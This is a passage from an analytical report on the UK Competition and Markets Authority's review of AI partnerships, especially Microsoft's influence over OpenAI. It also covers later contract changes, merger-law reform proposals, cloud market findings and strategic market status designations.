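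There was also evidence that OpenAI acted independently. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its existing business customers. In 2024 it announced ChatGPT features for Google Drive as well as for Microsoft's competing service. Macfarlanes concluded that concrete examples like these will matter in future cases about de facto control.

Microsoft also cited OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT into Apple devices. The CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with this arrangement, so the deal does not show whether OpenAI could have gone ahead against Microsoft's wishes.

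### How the companies' accounts changed

OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. It repeated in May 2024 that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources. In September 2024 it gave a markedly different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers. The CMA removed the list of inputs and most of the examples.

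The companies' documents supported some of this later account. But by then OpenAI also had a reason to stress Microsoft's power, because it was preparing to restructure and would have to negotiate the terms with Microsoft. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence.

Microsoft acknowledged in May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. This did little to harm its position in the inquiry, because the CMA could no longer review influence gained that long ago. Microsoft denied throughout the inquiry that it had de facto control of OpenAI.

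### A decision about the present

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but lacked the power to determine its commercial policy. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute.

The CMA found that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control and that "therefore" there had been no change of control. This reasoning has a gap, because Microsoft could in principle have gained de facto control in 2023 and lost it when the compute terms changed in January 2025. The CMA did not separately decide whether that had happened. It had a practical reason to concentrate on the present, since undoing control that Microsoft no longer had would achieve little. The other evidence of OpenAI's independence, such as its new investors and competing products, came before January 2025, so the CMA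 might have reached the same result without the new terms.

Macfarlanes suggested that the companies may have changed parts of the partnership in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA's scrutiny helped loosen an exclusive deal that it had no power to review. But companies could also use a long inquiry to change a deal until merger law no longer covered it, and Microsoft and OpenAI had plenty of time to make changes. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), almost 15 months of preliminary work came before the formal inquiry, which opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. However, the CMA linked the new compute terms to OpenAI's demand for computing power, which could explain them without any regulatory pressure.

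The decision applies only to the partnership "in its current form". The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, met the size tests or fell within the deadline. Even so, Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) reported the result as a clearance. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warning against reading it as a "clean bill of health".

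### What has changed since

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. The two companies also loosened their contracts at that time, and loosened them further in April 2026, as Microsoft (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

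| Term | March 2025 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Share of profits, up to a ceiling | About 27% of the company, with no ceiling on returns | Still a major shareholder |
| New compute | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion more of Azure services | Microsoft remains primary cloud partner |
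| Sales through other clouds | API exclusive to Azure | API products mostly exclusive to Azure; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 and include models after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030 and up to a cap |

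Microsoft had considerable bargaining power over the restructuring. The 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", and one of its executives testified that these covered the restructuring, according to GeekWire. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. In its decision, the CMA classed a right that Microsoft might use over the restructuring, apparently this approval right, as a financial investor's protection, but said the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

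Six days after the restructuring, OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's largest cloud rival. In early 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which expanded the cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026). Quartz (2026) relayed a report that Microsoft had considered suing both companies for breaching its exclusive rights. It also described an internal memo in which OpenAI's head of revenue said the original terms had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. The memo supports the CMA's view that the contracts constrained OpenAI, but the Amazon deal shows that OpenAI could still act against Microsoft's interests on a very large scale.

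The April 2026 amendment settled the dispute and removed much of the CMA's original worry that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival clouds. The financial ties between the two companies remain large. The investment newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*, put Microsoft's revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. That is about 7% of the total revenue in Microsoft's annual report. The newsletter put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 25%.

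There is no public sign that the CMA has looked at the partnership again. As of June 2026, its case page listed nothing after the full decision, published in April 2025. A new merger case would again require Microsoft's influence to rise to de facto control, but most of the contract changes have given OpenAI more independence.

The CMA is examining Microsoft under a different power. In October 2026 its *Proposed decision* (2026) set out a plan to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which would let the CMA impose rules on its conduct there. The final decision is due in 2027, and the CMA has listed AI features among the subjects for possible further work, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

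## Whether merger law could reach the risks Cardell described

The CMA closed its five AI inquiries without blocking or attaching conditions to any deal. It examined harm to competition in only one, the inquiry into Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team. Campaigners thought the CMA had given in to the government, while many business lawyers thought it had claimed too much power. The CMA could answer that Cardell had expected some deals to fall outside merger law.

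### Political pressure

Foxglove, a British group that campaigns and goes to court over the power of technology companies, attacked the closure of the Microsoft/OpenAI inquiry in March 2025. It told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year, then dropped it within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming its chair.

The previous chair, Marcus Bokkerink, had left in January 2025, two years into a five-year term. Officially, the business secretary "accepted" his resignation, but JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* says the chancellor ousted him for not sharing the government's "strategic direction". Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, became interim chair, and in May the government told the CMA to give more weight to economic growth. Cardell had also acknowledged that uncertainty over merger reviews could have a "chilling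 effect" on business. By early 2026 the law firm Paul Weiss was asking why the merger regime needed radical change when the CMA's interventions had already fallen sharply.

The CMA was clearly under pressure, but there is much less evidence that this changed any of its AI decisions. In May 2024, before Labour took office, it found that the Mistral partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law, and it found the same for the Amazon and Google partnerships before Bokkerink left. In February 2023, it had thought that Microsoft's new agreements with OpenAI probably left Microsoft's level of control unchanged. The CMA also stressed that its OpenAI decision was only about jurisdiction.

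Foxglove's suspicion is still hard to rule out. There is no clear line between influence and control, so an authority under pressure could decide a close case in the companies' favour without making an obvious mistake, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

The criticism is stronger for cases the CMA never opens. UK companies do not have to notify it of most mergers, so it has wide discretion over which ones to pursue. It does not appear to have opened a merger inquiry into another AI partnership or team hire since March 2025. Amazon has since agreed to invest heavily in OpenAI, which is the kind of partnership Cardell had promised to examine. The CMA may have looked at that deal privately, as it did with Microsoft's 2023 agreements.

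Political attitudes to enforcement may be changing. In September 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, urged the government to tell the CMA that bold enforcement is good for growth. According to Lawson's blog post *CMA* (2026), the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, replied that it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary".

### Breadth and delay

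The law firm Linklaters describes the CMA's merger jurisdiction as one of the broadest in the world. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, complains that the CMA has sometimes "flexed" its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK.

Among the AI cases, Inflection is the best example of what worries critics. Weil called the decision a significant expansion of how the CMA applies its powers. A company that recruits a rival's team must now consider merger law even if it buys no shares. The deal met the 25% threshold only because the CMA counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, which few employers would have foreseen.

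Otherwise, a company could escape review by hiring nearly all of a rival's staff and leaving the legal entity behind. Weil noted that not every transfer of employees will qualify. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the CMA said it had to be clear where it had jurisdiction over such arrangements to be sure they did no harm.

The complaint about delay is harder to answer. The CMA spent almost 15 months, or more than 300 working days, on preliminary work in the OpenAI case. The time limit for a phase 1 review does not start until the formal inquiry opens. *Refining Our Competition Regime*, the UK government's January 2026 consultation on changing the law, put the previous average for pre-notification work at 65 working days. The CMA's new target is 40.

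Although the CMA has been accused of reaching too far, it decided that four of the five deals fell outside its powers. But the lawyers are mainly concerned about predictability, because a company can spend months answering questions about a deal before it learns that the CMA had no power to review it.

### What the reviews clarified

Cardell had promised that the reviews would show where the legal boundary lay, and they partly did, notably for team hires and contracts for compute. But the law firm Ashurst, in its response to the government's 2026 consultation, still called uncertainty about jurisdiction the main practical problem in merger control.

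Knowing where the CMA's merger powers end also does not prevent harm from a deal that falls outside them. Cardell's warning that such deals might exist remains untested, because the CMA did not assess harm in the four cases it found to be outside its powers.

### The size tests since January 2025

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the size tests from 1 January 2025. It raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million and added a safe harbour for deals between small companies, as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn explained while the Act was still a bill. It also created a third, "hybrid" test, which depends mainly on the size of one party, usually the buyer. A deal has to pass only one of the three tests, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

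| Test | Condition since January 2025 | Amazon/Anthropic on the facts of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million | Fails |
| Share of supply | The parties together have at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one has UK turnover above £10 million | Fails |
| Hybrid | One party has at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | Probably passes |

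The hybrid test does not require the companies to supply the same thing, and the developer's UK sales can be small. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million, and Anthropic already had British users in 2024. The CMA would still have needed to find a product or service in which Amazon had a 33% share. Cloud computing is one candidate, since the CMA has put the share of Amazon Web Services (AWS) at up to 40%. If AWS's share were below 33%, the CMA could try another Amazon service.

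A new deal might now also meet the turnover test, because Anthropic has grown a great deal since 2024. A developer with worldwide turnover of £10 billion would reach the £100 million threshold if 1% of its sales were in the UK.

Even if the Amazon partnership had met a size test, the CMA would still have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's decision on Google suggests that non-voting shares and consultation rights do little to establish such influence on their own. The case for influence was stronger for Amazon, which was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and its partner in developing chips. The CMA could have found influence on those facts, but it is far from certain that it would have.

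The hybrid test would also have simplified the Inflection case. Microsoft's share of PC operating systems could have satisfied the 33% condition, so the CMA would not have needed to count ChatGPT as Microsoft's. The test would not have changed the outcome of the other three deals, because they fell outside merger law for reasons other than size.

### Proposals to narrow the law

The government's January 2026 proposals would move the law in the other direction. To calculate a share of supply, the CMA can currently use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The government proposed deleting that last phrase for both the share of supply test and the hybrid test. A company in Microsoft's position might then argue that visits to a chatbot website are not on the list, although the CMA could reply that they measure quantity.

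The government also proposed a closed list of factors for deciding whether an investor has material influence or de facto control:

- shares or voting rights, perhaps with a threshold such as 15%, or a smaller holding combined with other factors
- seats on the board or rights to appoint directors
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
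- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The last item is broad enough to cover most of what mattered in the AI cases, including contracts for compute, licences and distribution agreements. Amazon's and Google's right to be consulted by Anthropic's management is harder to place, though it might count as access to confidential information. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 put pressure on OpenAI's board but does not clearly match anything on the list. The list would probably narrow merger law's reach over AI deals modestly, mostly where influence is informal. Ministers could add factors later.

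The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, its response to the government, supports both lists and asks for no extra factors. Ashurst and Cleary Gottlieb thought the proposals did not go far enough, and Cleary Gottlieb wanted the law to require an acquisition of a minimum size. If that minimum applied to voting shares, Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic would be too small to meet it, whatever their contracts said. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* predicts that the risk of intervention will largely remain. For the consumer group Which?, McDonald's *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime* found too little evidence for several of the proposals.

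Other parts of the package could affect the CMA's independence. Independent panel members currently decide phase 2 cases, and the law keeps the chief executive and the chair out of them. The government wants committees that include CMA board members to decide them instead. It argues that this would make the CMA's leaders accountable for its biggest decisions, but JD Supra reports concern that it will reduce the CMA's independence. The change would have made no difference to the five AI cases, because none reached phase 2. The government also considered giving the business secretary a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance. The CMA did object to that, partly because it is an independent authority.

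The proposals are not yet law. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Competition Reform Bill on 13 May, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright took this as confirmation that the government meant to go ahead. The government changed over the summer. At the end of October, the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* page still said officials were analysing the responses.

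### Cloud computing

Some of the other powers Cardell mentioned in Washington do not depend on finding a merger. In a market investigation, the CMA can examine a whole market and impose remedies even if no company has broken the law. In July 2025 it concluded its investigation of cloud services, finding that AWS and Microsoft both had substantial and entrenched market power, protected by high barriers to entry, according to Macfarlanes.

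This finding is the best official support for the first step in Cardell's argument, that large firms have power over an input AI developers need. It also answers a question that was open when the CMA decided the Amazon/Anthropic case. But the finding concerns cloud services in general, so it does not by itself prove that either company has power over the specialised computing that developers use to train models.

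The CMA ended the investigation without imposing remedies on Microsoft or Amazon. Its final report recommended investigating whether to give them strategic market status in cloud services. In 2026 the CMA shelved those investigations, and the two companies agreed to make voluntary changes to their cloud practices. The trade publication ITPro reported a mixed reaction from the industry. The CMA has found market power in the part of the chain that worried Cardell most, and for now it is relying largely on the companies' cooperation to deal with it.

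### Strategic market status

The 2024 Act lets the CMA give a firm strategic market status if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK. The firm's turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA can then set rules for how the firm behaves in that activity. It does not have to show that the firm controls another company, which was the difficulty in most of the AI merger cases.

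The CMA has already applied this power to some AI services. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including the AI-written answers in its search results but not the Gemini assistant. In June 2026 it ordered Google to improve how it credits sources in AI search and to give publishers a way to opt out, according to a report listed in NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. Such an order protects the publishers whose work the AI draws on, but does much less for a rival model developer that needs compute or customers.

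The proposed designation of Microsoft in business software would come closer to addressing Cardell's concern that firms with popular products could distort the choice of model. The investigation covers the Copilot features inside Word, Excel and other Office programs, and the CMA said it would consider how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include, according to Macfarlanes. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is concerned about barriers to switching and is also looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot. If the CMA goes ahead with the designation, it could require Microsoft to let competing assistants work properly with Office. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027.

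A designation in business software would not let the CMA rewrite Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI, because the rules must relate to the designated activity. The CMA has also shown no sign yet of making a designation for foundation models or stand-alone AI assistants. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) responded with a statement about consumer law.

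Designation gives the CMA earlier notice of some partnerships. Under the 2024 Act, a designated firm must report certain deals before completing them. This duty starts when the firm reaches 15% of the shares or votes in a company with a UK connection and pays at least £25 million. If designated, Microsoft would have to report a new stake as large as the one it holds in OpenAI. It would not have to report a contract for compute that came without shares, or a hiring deal like the one with Inflection.
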